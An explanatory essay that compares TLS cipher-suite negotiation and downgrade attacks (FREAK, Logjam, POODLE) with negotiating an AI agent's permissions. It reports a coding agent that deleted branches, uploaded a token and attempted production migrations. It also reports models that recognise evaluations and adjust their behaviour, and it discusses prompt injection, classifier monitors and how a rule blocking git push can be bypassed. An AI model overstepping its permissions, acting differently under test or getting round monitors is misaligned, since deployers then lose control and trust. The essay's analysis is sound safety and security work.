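# What the TLS cipher-suite handshake suggests for agreeing on an AI agent's permissions

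## What are cipher suites and agent permissions, and why compare them?

Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that encrypts and authenticates most connections on the web. A browser and a website start a TLS connection with a handshake, in which they agree on the terms of the session. One of those terms is the cipher suite, the set of cryptographic algorithms that both sides will use. Each suite has a name and number listed in a public registry.

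An AI agent is a model together with the software that lets it take actions with tools. Before it starts work, somebody has to decide which actions it may take. Each vendor currently defines and names its own settings for this, and no public registry of agent safety settings appears to be in general use. Under the proposal examined here, agents and the people who run them would agree on permissions roughly as browsers and websites agree on cipher suites, by choosing named options from a shared list and checking that nobody tampered with the choice. The main alternative is to let the model choose its own safety mechanisms.

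### What TLS protects

TLS runs between two programs, a client and a server. The client, usually a browser, opens the connection, and the server answers. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current specification, calls each of them an endpoint. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, published the specification in July 2026 as RFC 9846, replacing a text from 2018.

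The client and server communicate over a network that neither controls. Rescorla aims to keep their connection secure even against an attacker with "complete control of the network", who can read, drop or rewrite any message in transit. The client should still be able to verify which server it has reached, so the server must always prove its identity. The client has to prove its own only if the server requests it. Only the client and server should be able to read the data, although an eavesdropper can still see roughly how much there is. Nobody should be able to change the data without the client or server detecting it.

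Encryption provides secrecy by scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Digital signatures and message authentication codes (MACs) make changes detectable. One party computes a digital signature from a message using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the key's owner and has not changed since. A MAC does a similar job with a single secret key that both parties hold. The other party can check it, but an outsider cannot tell from it which of the two produced it. In an ordinary TLS handshake, the server signs the messages exchanged up to that point and each side also sends a MAC over them, so the two sides can detect whether an attacker altered an earlier message.

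All of these tools come in many varieties, and two programs can only communicate if they use the same ones. A cipher suite is a named set of these tools that both programs can agree to use. A common one in TLS 1.3 is TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256. The first half of the name refers to AES, an encryption algorithm, with a 128-bit key and a mode of operation (GCM) that also detects tampering. SHA-256 is a hash function, which reduces a message of any length to a short fingerprint; TLS uses it to make keys and to compute the handshake's MAC. The client offers a list of suites, and the server picks one or ends the connection.

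### A coding agent and its permissions

Suppose a software company gives a coding agent access to a project and tells it to fix a failing test. The agent has to read files and run commands, including at least the one that runs the tests. It may also need to reach the network to download a missing package. Each kind of access carries a risk, since the files may include a stored password, a command may delete something, and a network connection can be used to send the password outside the company.

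Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of cases in which the company's coding agent misbehaved. The agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to run database migrations against a live production system. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model was trying to help but went further than the user wanted. The company also plans for honest mistakes about how far an action reaches, for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker plants in a file or web page for the agent to read), and for a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen a misaligned model in practice when it wrote the post, though it tests each model for misalignment before release.

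*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines an AI agent by its behaviour, as an AI that can make plans, carry out multi-step tasks and act on its environment "with little to no human oversight". For permissions, it helps to look instead at how the agent is built, because talk about "what the agent may do" tends to blur its parts together. A language model on its own only produces output. Some of that output is a request to use a tool, such as "run the tests", and other software has to carry the request out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the tools and the code that joins them to the model "scaffolding". The part that matters most here is the runtime, which is the software around the model that carries out its tool calls and can refuse them.

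The deployer is the person or organisation that runs the agent and answers for what it may do. In the example, the deployer is the software company, which may have bought the model from one firm and the runtime from another. Casper and colleagues stress in their companion report on agents that much of the responsibility falls on deployers, "who in practice control what agents can do", because developers cannot enforce limits in environments they do not control.

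A permission is an action that the runtime lets the agent take, which makes it different from an instruction. The company could write "stay off the network" in the agent's prompt, and the model would probably comply, but its compliance would matter much less if the runtime blocked network access. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, says that the runtime, not the model, enforces the permission rules, while text in the prompt affects only what the model tries to do. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to the limits on its coding agent, Codex, similarly says that with enforced limits, users need not rely on the agent's intentions alone.

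Enforced permissions can still miss actions they are meant to block. Anthropic warns in the same documentation that a rule against commands beginning with `git push`, which publishes code to a shared repository, will miss the same command written as `git -C . push`. For limits that must hold, it recommends a sandbox, which restricts the program from outside regardless of how the command is written. Cipher suites leave little room for such ambiguity, since any two correct implementations of AES produce the same output from the same key and input.

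### The shared problem

In both settings, two parties with different software and preferences have to agree on protections before work starts. A new browser may connect to a server that nobody has updated in years. The browser's makers want the strongest algorithms, while the server's operator may care more about keeping old customers connected. Similarly, the software company wants its test fixed without any data leaving the premises, but the agent's developer may have built it to work best with a full command line and an open connection. In each case, the settings have to be strict enough to provide useful protection but still allow the job to be done.

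Somoza (2026), in *Agent Trust Negotiation*, asks how two agents can reach an agreement that each can verify "before any task begins". This is an experimental draft that one independent author submitted to the IETF, and its six-month term ended on 30 November 2026. It is evidence that a protocol designer sees a gap here, but it gives very little reason to think anyone has filled it.

A person could instead approve each action, with no advance agreement. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission prompts they see, and that people who face many prompts stop paying close attention. Some of those approvals were surely correct, so the figure does not directly measure carelessness, but it suggests that prompting at every step is a poor substitute for sensible initial settings. Browsers do not prompt users to approve encryption algorithms, and it seems very unlikely that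 doing so would improve web security.

The two parties are less obvious in the agent's case. They might be two agents from different companies, as in Somoza's draft, or an agent and an outside service it wants to use. They might also be the deployer and the model. In that last case, the runtime can act for the deployer by applying the deployer's configuration, and the model is a party to the agreement only if someone lets it influence the terms.

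### Four meanings of "letting the model choose"

Giving the model a say can mean at least four things, and they hand over very different amounts of control.

In the most limited version, which is also the most like a cipher suite, people write a fixed menu of options in advance and the model picks one. Codex already has such a menu, but the user does the picking. Its modes range from read-only, through editing and running routine commands inside the project, to full access. If the model picked instead, it would choose the middle mode for itself when faced with the failing test. The worst it could do is pick the loosest mode, so whoever writes the menu also limits the damage.

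A model could also write its own rules for a task. Before working on the failing test, the coding agent might declare that it will edit files in one folder, run one command and download from one package site, and do nothing else. Such rules could fit the job far better than any entry on a general menu. They could also contain a deliberate or accidental gap, which a deployer would have to read them closely to find. Without that review, or an outer limit the model cannot change, the deployer has no bound on what the rules permit.

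Some systems judge each action as it comes instead of settling the details in advance. Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code does this for the riskier actions. A classifier, which is also a language model, reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed tool call, then allows or blocks the call. The classifier is separate from the agent, and Anthropic removes the agent's own prose from the classifier's input so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. A model still makes the decision, but it isn't the agent whose action is being judged.

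In the loosest arrangement, an agent bargains with another agent in free text. Suppose the missing package belongs to a supplier whose own agent controls access to it. The two agents could write back and forth until they agreed on what the coding agent may download and what it must reveal in return. Nothing fixes in advance what they can agree to, and either can try to persuade the other. Somoza's draft describes a much stricter arrangement, in which messages have set fields, a published rule computes the overlap between the two agents' offers, and there can be at most two counter-offers.

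The later sections discuss these four separately because results for one are weak evidence about the others. For instance, a model that blocks most dangerous commands when used as a classifier may still write unsound rules for itself.

### The trouble with "capability"

Much of the writing on agents uses "capability" where it might seem to mean "permission", and the word has at least three senses. In agent protocols it usually means an optional feature. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools and data. In its November 2025 specification, "capability negotiation" settles which optional parts of the protocol a session will use. MCP's July 2026 release dropped the opening handshake, so a client's capabilities now travel with each request, but they are still features. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, uses the word in the same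 way, and Google Cloud's *AgentCapabilities* lists features such as streaming and push notifications.

In Somoza's draft, a "capability" is close to a permission. It names actions, the resources they apply to, and limits such as a maximum cost. AI researchers generally use the word to mean an ability. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in real-world use, defines a model's capabilities as the tasks, functions and behaviours that it can reliably perform.

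A coding agent can therefore be capable of deleting a database, have no permission to do so, and use a protocol whose capabilities field describes neither fact. Someone who reads about "capability negotiation" in the MCP specification could easily conclude that agents already negotiate their safety settings, when the passage is about protocol features. "Permission" is the clearer word for what a runtime allows.

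### Where the comparison could fail

The comparison between cipher suites and permission settings is an analogy, and it may fit the initial negotiation without fitting what follows. TLS is designed to protect against an attacker on the network, on the assumption that the endpoints will behave properly. A fraudulent shop can have a working TLS connection, which protects a customer's card number from others on the network but still delivers it to the thief.

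Suppose a coding agent agrees to stay off the network, and signatures and MACs confirm that nobody altered the agreement. The deployer then knows what the agent accepted, but not whether it will comply. The runtime can provide most of the missing assurance about network access by blocking the connection. It is harder to see what would provide it for a promise such as "report any mistake you make", where the deployer depends on the model's disposition to keep to what it agreed.

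Testing the model first helps only to a limited extent. Casper and colleagues report that some leading models can recognise when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, which has already undermined some safety tests. Good behaviour under test is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, though this doesn't prove that such a model would break an agreement. The most important question for the analogy is then what changes when the other party, rather than the network, may be the problem.

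## How do a TLS client and server agree on a cipher suite?

The client sends a list of cipher suites and the server picks one, which takes two messages. Most of the remaining handshake proves who the server is and checks that both sides saw the same messages. The server has a lot of freedom in how it picks, and people who write and configure TLS software disagree about how it should choose.

### The messages in order

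The steps below describe a client's first connection to a server using TLS 1.3. A returning client can reuse a secret from an earlier connection and skip some of them.

The client first sends a message called ClientHello. It contains 32 random bytes, the TLS versions the client supports, and its cipher suites "in descending order of client preference", as Rescorla specifies. Each suite is identified by two bytes, so a browser whose first choice is TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256 starts its list with 13 01 (in hexadecimal). The ClientHello also lists the signature algorithms the client can check and the key-exchange methods it supports, which TLS calls groups.

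Key exchange lets two parties who have never met agree on a shared secret while an eavesdropper listens. In the classic version, Diffie–Hellman, both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The client picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, the remainder after dividing gᵃ by p. The server picks its own secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, so both end up with gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper who sees only the two transmitted numbers has no practical way to compute this shared secret. Elliptic-curve versions follow the same pattern with different arithmetic.

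In TLS, each side sends the other a number called a key share. To save time, the client usually includes one or more key shares in the ClientHello, before the server has chosen a group.

The server ignores any suites it doesn't recognise or won't use, and picks one of the rest. Its reply, the ServerHello, names that suite and carries the server's key share. Both sides can now compute the shared secret, and they use the chosen suite to encrypt the rest of the handshake.

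The server then sends a few more messages, normally without waiting for an answer. EncryptedExtensions carries settings that don't affect the keys. Certificate ties the server's name to a public key. CertificateVerify is a signature over the handshake so far, which proves that the server holds the matching private key. Finished is a MAC over the handshake. The client checks all of this and sends its own Finished message, after which it can request a page. If the server has asked the client to identify itself, the client sends its own certificate and signature just before its Finished message.

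Sometimes the client lists a group that the server supports but sends a key share only for one that it doesn't. The server then replies with a HelloRetryRequest naming a group it supports, and the client sends a second ClientHello with a key share for that group. This adds a round trip. The client may not add suites or reorder its list on the second attempt, so the retry isn't a counter-offer in the usual sense. The client must abort if the ServerHello names a different suite from the one in the HelloRetryRequest, or if the server asks for a second retry.

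If the client and server have no suite in common, the server must abort the handshake with one of two error messages, which TLS calls alerts. The general one is "handshake_failure", but the server can send "insufficient_security" instead when it requires stronger security than the client supports. The connection then closes without either side proposing a compromise.

In TLS 1.3, the agreed cipher suite lasts for the whole connection. The client and server can refresh their keys, but to change the suite they have to open a new connection. Earlier versions of TLS let them renegotiate partway through.

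### What is in a suite's name?

A cipher suite specifies less in TLS 1.3 than in TLS 1.2. In a typical TLS 1.2 name, such as TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_GCM_SHA256, the part before "WITH" specifies how the two sides set up the connection, and the part after it specifies how they protect the data.

- ECDHE is the key exchange, elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. The final E stands for "ephemeral", meaning that the parties make new secrets for the exchange and do not rely on a permanent key. This provides forward secrecy: someone who records the traffic today and steals the server's private key next year still can't decrypt the recording.
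- RSA is the type of signature with which the server proves its identity. The server needs an RSA certificate to use this suite.
- AES_128_GCM and SHA256 are the same cipher and hash function as in TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256.

The hash at the end of a suite's name can serve different purposes in different suites. Mozilla's configuration guide, *Server Side TLS*, lists no separate MAC algorithm for the data in this GCM suite, because GCM detects tampering by itself. For an older suite that uses AES in CBC mode and also ends in SHA256, the guide lists SHA256 as the MAC.

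TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256, a TLS 1.3 suite, specifies only the cipher and the hash. Mozilla's table lists its key exchange and authentication as "any". The client and server still have to agree on both, using other lists in the ClientHello.

| What they settle | In TLS 1.2 | In TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | ECDHE, in the suite | separate list of groups, with key shares |
| Server's signature | RSA, in the suite | separate list of signature algorithms |
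| Encryption of data | AES_128_GCM, in the suite | AES_128_GCM, in the suite |
| Hash | SHA256, in the suite | SHA256, in the suite |

On a first visit, a TLS 1.3 server can combine any shared cipher with any shared group and any signature that suits its certificate. In TLS 1.2, the choices constrain each other. A server with only an elliptic-curve certificate cannot use the RSA suite above, even if both sides support the rest of it. TLS 1.2 also has separate lists for curves and signature algorithms. Valsorda describes the result as "a complex web of inter-dependencies" in *Automatic Cipher Suite Ordering in crypto/tls*.

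Separating the choices also shortens the list of suites. Mozilla's recommended configuration for a general-purpose server lists nine suites for TLS 1.2, because it pairs each of three ciphers with three combinations of key exchange and signature. For TLS 1.3 it lists only three, one for each of the same ciphers.

However, the two sides can now fail to overlap in more places. A client and server that share a suite but no group still can't make an ordinary connection. Rescorla reduces that risk by requiring every compliant program to support at least TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256, one specific elliptic-curve group and three signature algorithms. Application standards can set other requirements, and an operator can still turn off options that a program supports.

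TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3 draw their cipher suite numbers from the same space, but neither version can use the other's suites. A browser that supports both versions therefore puts both kinds of suite in one list, and the server's choice of version determines which are eligible.

### A worked example

Suppose an old internet-connected television contacts a server over TLS 1.2. The server has an RSA certificate. Each side supports three cipher suites, listed in order of preference.

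| Rank | Television (client) | Server |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA | TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_256_GCM_SHA384 |
| 2 | TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_GCM_SHA256 | TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_GCM_SHA256 |
| 3 | TLS_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA | TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_CBC_SHA |

The two suites on both lists are ECDHE with AES-128-GCM and ECDHE with AES-128-CBC. CBC is an older way of using AES that programmers have repeatedly implemented insecurely, so GCM is the better choice.

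If the server follows its own order, it skips AES-256-GCM, which the television did not offer, and selects AES-128-GCM, which the television did offer. If the server follows the client's order, it selects AES-128-CBC, because that is first on the television's list and the server accepts it. The lists are the same in both cases, but the television gets weaker protection in the second because of one setting on the server.

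Now suppose the server's operator raises its floor, the weakest option it will accept before it refuses to connect.

| Weakest suite the server accepts | Result in server's order | Result in client's order |
|---|---|---|
| AES-128-CBC | AES-128-GCM | AES-128-CBC |
| AES-128-GCM | AES-128-GCM | AES-128-GCM |
| AES-256-GCM | no connection | no connection |

Removing CBC prevents the bad result, regardless of whose order the server follows. Removing AES-128-GCM as well leaves only a suite that the television doesn't support, so the server sends "insufficient_security" and the television's owner sees an error. The stricter minimum doesn't help the owner, because the only connection it blocks was reasonably secure.

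### Whose order should the server follow?

The client orders its list by preference, but the specification doesn't require the server to follow that order. Valsorda writes that the server "is free to pick from it however it wants". Servers usually choose the first shared suite in either the client's order or their own, depending on how their operators configured them.

Some server software always follows the client's order of preference. In *libSSL should allow server to negotiate a cipher suite in an order, different from the client's*, Pierre reports that servers built on NSS, a cryptographic library, take the first suite in the ClientHello that they have enabled. He complains, much as in the television example, that some clients put AES-128 ahead of AES-256 and a server administrator who prefers AES-256 can't do anything about it.

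An outside tester can find out which rule a server follows by connecting twice with the same suites in a different order. *Testing Cipher Suite Preference*, from the TLS handbook publisher Feisty Duck, does this with a live server. Over TLS 1.2, the server picked the same strong suite even after the tester moved it to the end of the list, but over TLS 1.3 it did not enforce an order of its own.

This variety is partly historical. Operators once used the server's order to respond quickly to new attacks. In 2011, researchers found an attack on CBC suites that only clients could fix, so operators moved RC4, an unaffected cipher, to the top of their lists. Two years later it was clear that RC4 was itself broken, and they moved back to CBC. But servers tended to get updates more slowly than clients, which made their preferences less trustworthy, and following the client's order became a common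 default. Valsorda thinks this argument is now only partly right. Browsers update themselves and are usually ahead of the average server, but many old devices will never receive another update, and for them it is safer to follow the order of an up-to-date server.

Guidance written with old clients in mind therefore tends to favour the server's preferences. *Recommendations for Secure Use of Transport Layer Security (TLS)* (Sheffer, Saint-Andre and Fossati, 2022), the IETF's statement of best current practice, says that in TLS 1.2 clients should list TLS_ECDHE_RSA_WITH_AES_128_GCM_SHA256 first, and servers must prefer it to any weaker suite wherever it appears in the client's list. A server that gave the television CBC while AES-128-GCM was available would break this rule. Ristić, in *Prioritize the Best Cipher Suites*, goes further and advises operators to enforce the server's order wherever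 possible, on the grounds that the server sees what the client supports and can choose the best option.

The argument for following the client's order is mainly about hardware. AES-GCM is fast on processors with special instructions for it, but it is hard to implement efficiently and securely without them. ChaCha20-Poly1305, another cipher, runs well on ordinary processors. A cheap phone without those instructions might list ChaCha20 first, then AES-128-GCM and AES-256-GCM. A server that followed its own, opposite order would pick AES-256-GCM, and the phone would use more time and battery on every page. If the server followed the phone's order, it would pick ChaCha20 instead, with no meaningful loss of security.

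Version 5.7 of Mozilla's guide recommends the client's order in two of its three configurations, because those two allow only strong suites and the client has the best information about whether its device has fast AES hardware. The third configuration includes weak suites for servers that must still accept very old clients, so there Mozilla lets the server choose. Mozilla's *Security/Server Side TLS* wiki page now directs readers to a community working group that has taken over the public guidelines. The Apache Software Foundation's *TLS security configuration* also lets modern clients choose from the server's allowed list, because browsers usually pick the best cipher for the device they run on.

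Most of this advice can be reconciled because it assumes different lists of enabled suites. If weak suites are still enabled, a client that orders its preferences badly can end up with one, so the server should choose. Once the operator has removed the weak suites, the choice affects little besides speed, and the client generally has better information about that. Ristić's blanket advice to let the server choose seems too strong for a server with no weak suites, though following it would only slow some phones slightly and would not endanger anyone.

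A server can also combine the two approaches. Feisty Duck's *Use Fast Cryptographic Primitives* describes a feature that first appeared in BoringSSL, a TLS library. The server follows its own order of preference but picks ChaCha20 if the client ranks it above AES. OpenSSL, another widely used library, has since added an option for this.

Go's standard library does something similar automatically. Since version 1.17, it has ignored the setting that used to determine whether the client's or the server's order of preference applied. For TLS 1.3, a Go server prefers ChaCha20 unless both sides appear to have AES hardware. It ranks AES-128 above AES-256 because AES-128 is faster. The server can inspect its own processor but not the client's, so it uses the client's order mainly as evidence of the client's hardware. If the client lists AES-GCM first, the server assumes it has AES hardware.

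Recommendations differ on whether to prefer AES-128 or AES-256. Sheffer and colleagues say that a TLS 1.2 server should prefer a stronger suite, such as one with AES-256, unless it has a compelling reason not to, like a serious loss of performance. Valsorda saw no benefit from the longer key in TLS and ranked AES-128 first in both versions. Both ciphers are strong enough that the choice is unlikely to make a noticeable difference to the security of an ordinary website's visitors.

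### What the server cannot choose

A server can select only a suite that the client offered. If the server selects any other suite in its ServerHello, the client must abort the handshake with an "illegal_parameter" alert. In the worked example, the server's operator could configure it to accept only AES-256-GCM, but could not make the television use that suite.

Similar limits apply to the other choices. The server must pick a TLS version from the client's list, and its key share must belong to a group for which the client has also sent a key share. The rule for signatures is slightly looser and, unlike the rule for cipher suites, allows an exception. If a server has no certificate chain that fits the client's list of signature algorithms, Rescorla advises it to send a chain anyway, and the client can decide whether to accept it.

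The client can therefore rule out weaker suites by leaving them off the list. Listing a weak suite last gives little protection, since a server that follows its own order of preference may still pick it. The client also has to support every suite it lists, apart from dummy values that some clients include to check that servers ignore entries they don't recognise. By listing a genuine suite, the client in effect consents in advance to using it.

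The client receives much less information about the server. A ServerHello contains one suite and no explanation, so the client cannot determine whether the server followed its own preference order, followed the client's or had only one suite enabled. The client can check that it offered the chosen suite, but this is reassuring only if its list reached the server unchanged, and an attacker who controls the network may try to alter the list in transit.

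## How does TLS stop an attacker from forcing a weaker choice?

TLS grew out of an older protocol called SSL. In SSL 2.0, an attacker on the network could rewrite the opening messages to offer only the weakest suite, or even one with no encryption, and neither side would notice, as Alashwali and Rasmussen recount in *What's in a Downgrade?* (2018). Since SSL 3.0, both sides have had to check at the end of the handshake that they saw the same messages. Researchers have still found several ways to carry out downgrade attacks, which make two parties settle on weaker protection than they would have chosen without interference.

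### What counts as a downgrade?

A weak connection can occur without an attack. The television in the earlier example gets AES-128-CBC whenever the server follows the client's order, even though nobody has tampered with the messages. *Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) therefore compares the outcome of a handshake with the outcome the same two configurations would have produced without an attacker.

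Their definition uses four pieces of notation:

- cfg is one party's configuration, including the versions and algorithms it accepts and its order of preference.
- mode is the result of the negotiation, such as a version, a suite and a key-exchange group.
- Nego(cfg, cfg′) is the mode that the two configurations produce when nobody interferes.
- DP(cfg, cfg′) is true for the pairs of configurations that the protocol is meant to protect.

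Let π be one party's session and π′ the matching session at the other end. In TLS, two sessions match if they have the same pair of random values from the hello messages. Session π has suffered a downgrade when

π.complete = true, DP(π.cfg, π′.cfg) holds, and π.mode ≠ Nego(π.cfg, π′.cfg).

A downgrade succeeds when a party finishes the handshake with settings other than those its configuration and its partner's call for, even though the protocol should protect those configurations. A protocol is downgrade secure, for a given DP, if an attacker has only a negligible chance of causing this.

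If the server in the television example follows its own order, Nego gives AES-128-GCM. An attacker who deletes that suite from the television's list and gets both sides to finish with CBC has carried out a downgrade. If the server follows the television's order, Nego gives CBC even without an attack, so finishing with CBC satisfies the definition of downgrade security, though the protection is worse. Downgrade security guarantees that the configurations decide the result, but the people who write them are responsible for making it a good one.

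The definition covers only sessions that complete, because no protocol can stop an attacker who controls the network from cutting the connection.

The strength of the guarantee depends on DP. For SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, Bhargavan and colleagues prove downgrade security for one side whatever algorithms the other side's configuration allows, provided the keys are honest and the signature algorithms are strong. For TLS 1.2, they could prove a comparable result only with a much narrower DP, which in effect requires every algorithm the two sides might negotiate to be strong.

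When a protocol meets the definition, the two parties can safely keep weak options at the bottom of their lists, as long as they would never choose those options without an attacker's interference.

### The Finished check and its weakness

TLS performs its check with the Finished messages. Each side keeps a transcript, the full record of the handshake messages it has sent and received. In TLS 1.2, simplifying slightly, it then computes

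Finished = MAC(ms, H(transcript)), where ms = KDF(gᵃᵇ, client's random value, server's random value).

H is a hash function, and KDF is a key-derivation function that turns the shared secret from the key exchange into a key. Each side checks the other's Finished message against its own transcript.

If the attacker deletes AES-128-GCM from the television's list, the television's transcript contains three suites and the server's contains two. The hashes differ, so the check fails and the connection closes. To hide the change, the attacker would have to compute a valid MAC for the television's transcript. That requires ms, which in turn requires gᵃᵇ, which a strong key exchange keeps secret.

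According to *A Messy State of the Union*, by Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, this check is meant to ensure that if one party accepts only secure versions, suites and extensions, all its sessions use only those, regardless of what the other party supports.

However, the check depends on the negotiation it is meant to protect, because its key comes from the key exchange that the two sides have just negotiated. If an attacker can steer them into a weak exchange and break it before the Finished messages are due, the attacker can compute the master secret (ms) and forge the check. Both sides then accept the handshake without detecting the tampering.

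In the Diffie–Hellman suites of TLS 1.0 to 1.2, the server also signs part of the handshake with its permanent key, and breaking a weak key exchange doesn't help an attacker forge that signature. But the signature covers only the two random values and the server's key-exchange numbers, not the name of the suite, so the client can't use it to check which suite the server chose.

### FREAK

In the 1990s, US export rules limited the strength of cryptography, so SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 included "export" suites with keys of at most 512 bits. Many servers still accepted those suites in 2015, long after the rules had changed, to support old clients. Two attacks published that year exploited this.

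The FREAK attack (Factoring RSA Export Keys) targeted RSA key exchange, in which the client invents a secret and sends it to the server, encrypted with the public key in the server's certificate. In the export version, the server first sends a temporary 512-bit public key, signed with its permanent key, and the client encrypts the secret with the temporary key instead.

In the attack, the client asked for ordinary RSA. The attacker changed the request to export RSA on its way to the server, and changed the server's answer back to ordinary RSA. The server also sent a message containing its signed 512-bit key. Ordinary RSA doesn't use that message, so the client should have ended the handshake, but several widely used TLS libraries, including OpenSSL, accepted the short key and encrypted the secret with it. The attacker could then factor the key, decrypt the secret and forge the Finished messages.

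Factoring takes far longer than a handshake. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) reports that factoring one 512-bit key takes about four days on a single 36-core server. But many servers made one temporary key and reused it until they shut down, so an attacker could factor it in advance.

Bhargavan and colleagues trace FREAK to a failure of negotiation correctness, a more basic property that requires a party never to complete a handshake in a mode its own configuration rules out. The client's code failed to enforce the client's list, although the list itself was sound.

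Censys' *The FREAK Attack* uses internet-wide scans to report the share of servers that accepted export RSA on 3 March 2015, the day the discoverers announced the attack, and at a later date.

| HTTPS servers | 3 March | Later scan |
|---|---|---|
| With certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| All | 26.3% | 11.8% |
| At the million most popular domain names | 9.6% | 8.5% |

HTTPS is ordinary web traffic carried over TLS. The large fall in the first row and the small one in the last suggest that a few big operators may have accounted for much of the early improvement. An attack needed both a faulty client and a server that accepted export suites, so updating the client's software or changing the server's configuration was enough to prevent it.

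### Logjam

Logjam needed no programming mistake. It affected suites that use ephemeral Diffie–Hellman with a large prime p, known as DHE, and the client could follow the TLS 1.2 specification correctly throughout. Adrian and colleagues, who discovered it, describe the steps:

1. The client offers ordinary DHE suites.
2. The attacker replaces them with DHE_EXPORT, the 512-bit version.
3. The server picks DHE_EXPORT. It sends a 512-bit prime p, the number g and its key share gᵇ, with a signature over those numbers and the two random values.
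4. The attacker rewrites the ServerHello so that it names an ordinary DHE suite, but forwards the signed message unchanged.
5. The client verifies the signature, which is genuine, and takes the short prime as the server's choice for ordinary DHE. It replies with gᵃ.
6. The attacker works out b from gᵇ, computes the session keys and completes the handshake with the client, using a forged Finished message.

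The client never offered or saw an export suite. The deception worked because export and ordinary DHE use messages of the same form, and the signature did not indicate which one the server had chosen.

The attacker has to finish step 6 before the client gives up. This can be practical because most of the work of finding b depends only on p, so it can be done in advance. Servers rarely made their own primes, and two primes accounted for 92.3% of the popular sites that supported DHE_EXPORT. After a week of computation for each prime, Adrian and colleagues could break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds.

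Some command-line programs will wait that long. Browsers usually won't, but the researchers found that they could keep Firefox waiting indefinitely by sending it TLS warnings, which reset its timer and had no other effect. Some servers also reused the same b. Microsoft's TLS library kept it for two hours, so an attacker who worked out b from one connection could use it on later ones.

The attack could be used against 8.4% of HTTPS sites among the million most popular domains and 3.4% of all HTTPS servers with browser-trusted certificates. The main browsers responded by refusing short primes, and Chrome stopped supporting this form of Diffie–Hellman. Adrian and colleagues advised server operators to turn off DHE_EXPORT and use primes of at least 2,048 bits.

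### POODLE and the problem with retrying

*This POODLE Bites* (Möller, Duong and Kotowicz, 2014) showed how an attacker could get a modern browser and a modern server to use SSL 3.0. That version was nearly 18 years old, and much better ones had long since replaced it for most purposes. The handshake also authenticated the choice of version, so the browser and server should have settled on TLS.

The attack relied on a workaround for faulty servers. When a client offers a newer TLS version than the server supports, the server should reply with the newest version it does support, but many servers rejected the connection instead. Browsers then tried again with an older version so that users could still reach those sites.

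An attacker could trigger the same retries by blocking connection attempts. When the browser offered TLS 1.2, the attacker blocked the message. The browser then tried older versions, and the attacker blocked those too, until the browser offered SSL 3.0. The attacker let that offer through, and the server accepted it.

The rest of the attack used a flaw in how SSL 3.0 pads data encrypted in CBC mode. The server ignored the contents of most of the padding, so an attacker could replace the padding with an encrypted block copied from elsewhere in the message. The server accepted the altered message about once in 256 attempts, and each acceptance revealed one byte of the copied block. With enough repeated requests, the attacker could recover a login cookie.

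The Finished check did not protect against the retries. In the final handshake, the browser itself offered SSL 3.0 and the server chose it, so their transcripts matched. The attacker had interfered with earlier handshakes, which never completed, so their transcripts were never compared.

Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014) reports that nearly all browsers still supported SSL 3.0. In early 2015, close to a third of popular HTTPS sites still accepted it. Turning it off in either the browser or the server prevents the attack. The same pattern appears outside the web. Bhargavan and colleagues point out that IKE, a protocol used to set up private networks, falls back from version 2 to version 1 after a failure, and version 1 cannot authenticate the highest version each side supports.

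For clients that still needed to retry, the IETF published a fallback signal in RFC 7507. A client retrying with an older version adds a special value, TLS_FALLBACK_SCSV, to its list of cipher suites. The client uses this value, which isn't a real suite, to tell the server that an earlier attempt failed and that it is now offering a version below the highest it supports. If the server supports a newer version than the one offered, the earlier failure was suspicious, and the server aborts the connection. An old server ignores the value, as it would any unknown suite, so the connection goes ahead.

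An attacker might try to delete the signal, but the retry has its own transcript, which the Finished check covers. The signal is therefore only as reliable as the older version's Finished check, and it works only if both sides support it.

An earlier attempt to protect the version number introduced a new weakness. In RSA key exchange, the client puts the number of the newest TLS version it supports inside the encrypted secret, where an attacker can't change it. But many servers reacted differently depending on whether that number was right, and Bhargavan and colleagues cite work by Klíma and others that used the difference to decrypt the secrets.

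### What TLS 1.3 changed

TLS 1.3 stops an attacker from forcing a weaker suite because the server's CertificateVerify signature covers both the client's full list of suites and the server's choice. An attacker who alters either one has to forge a signature made with the server's long-term key, and breaking a weak key exchange doesn't let them do that.

Logjam would fail against this design at step 5. The server would sign a transcript in which the client offered only DHE_EXPORT, but the client would check the signature against its own transcript, in which it offered ordinary DHE, and find the signature invalid.

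Bhargavan and colleagues found three downgrades that were still possible in Draft 10 of TLS 1.3, even though it already had the new signature. An attacker could rewrite the client's message so that the server chose TLS 1.2, or block TLS 1.3 connections until the client fell back to TLS 1.2. Either way, the attacker could then use an attack on TLS 1.2. The draft also restarted the transcript whenever the server asked for a different key share, so an attacker could fake such a request and make the two sides use a less preferred group.

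The researchers worked with the TLS working group on fixes, which went into Draft 11. The transcript now continues through a retry, and the server adds a marker to its random value to protect the choice of version.

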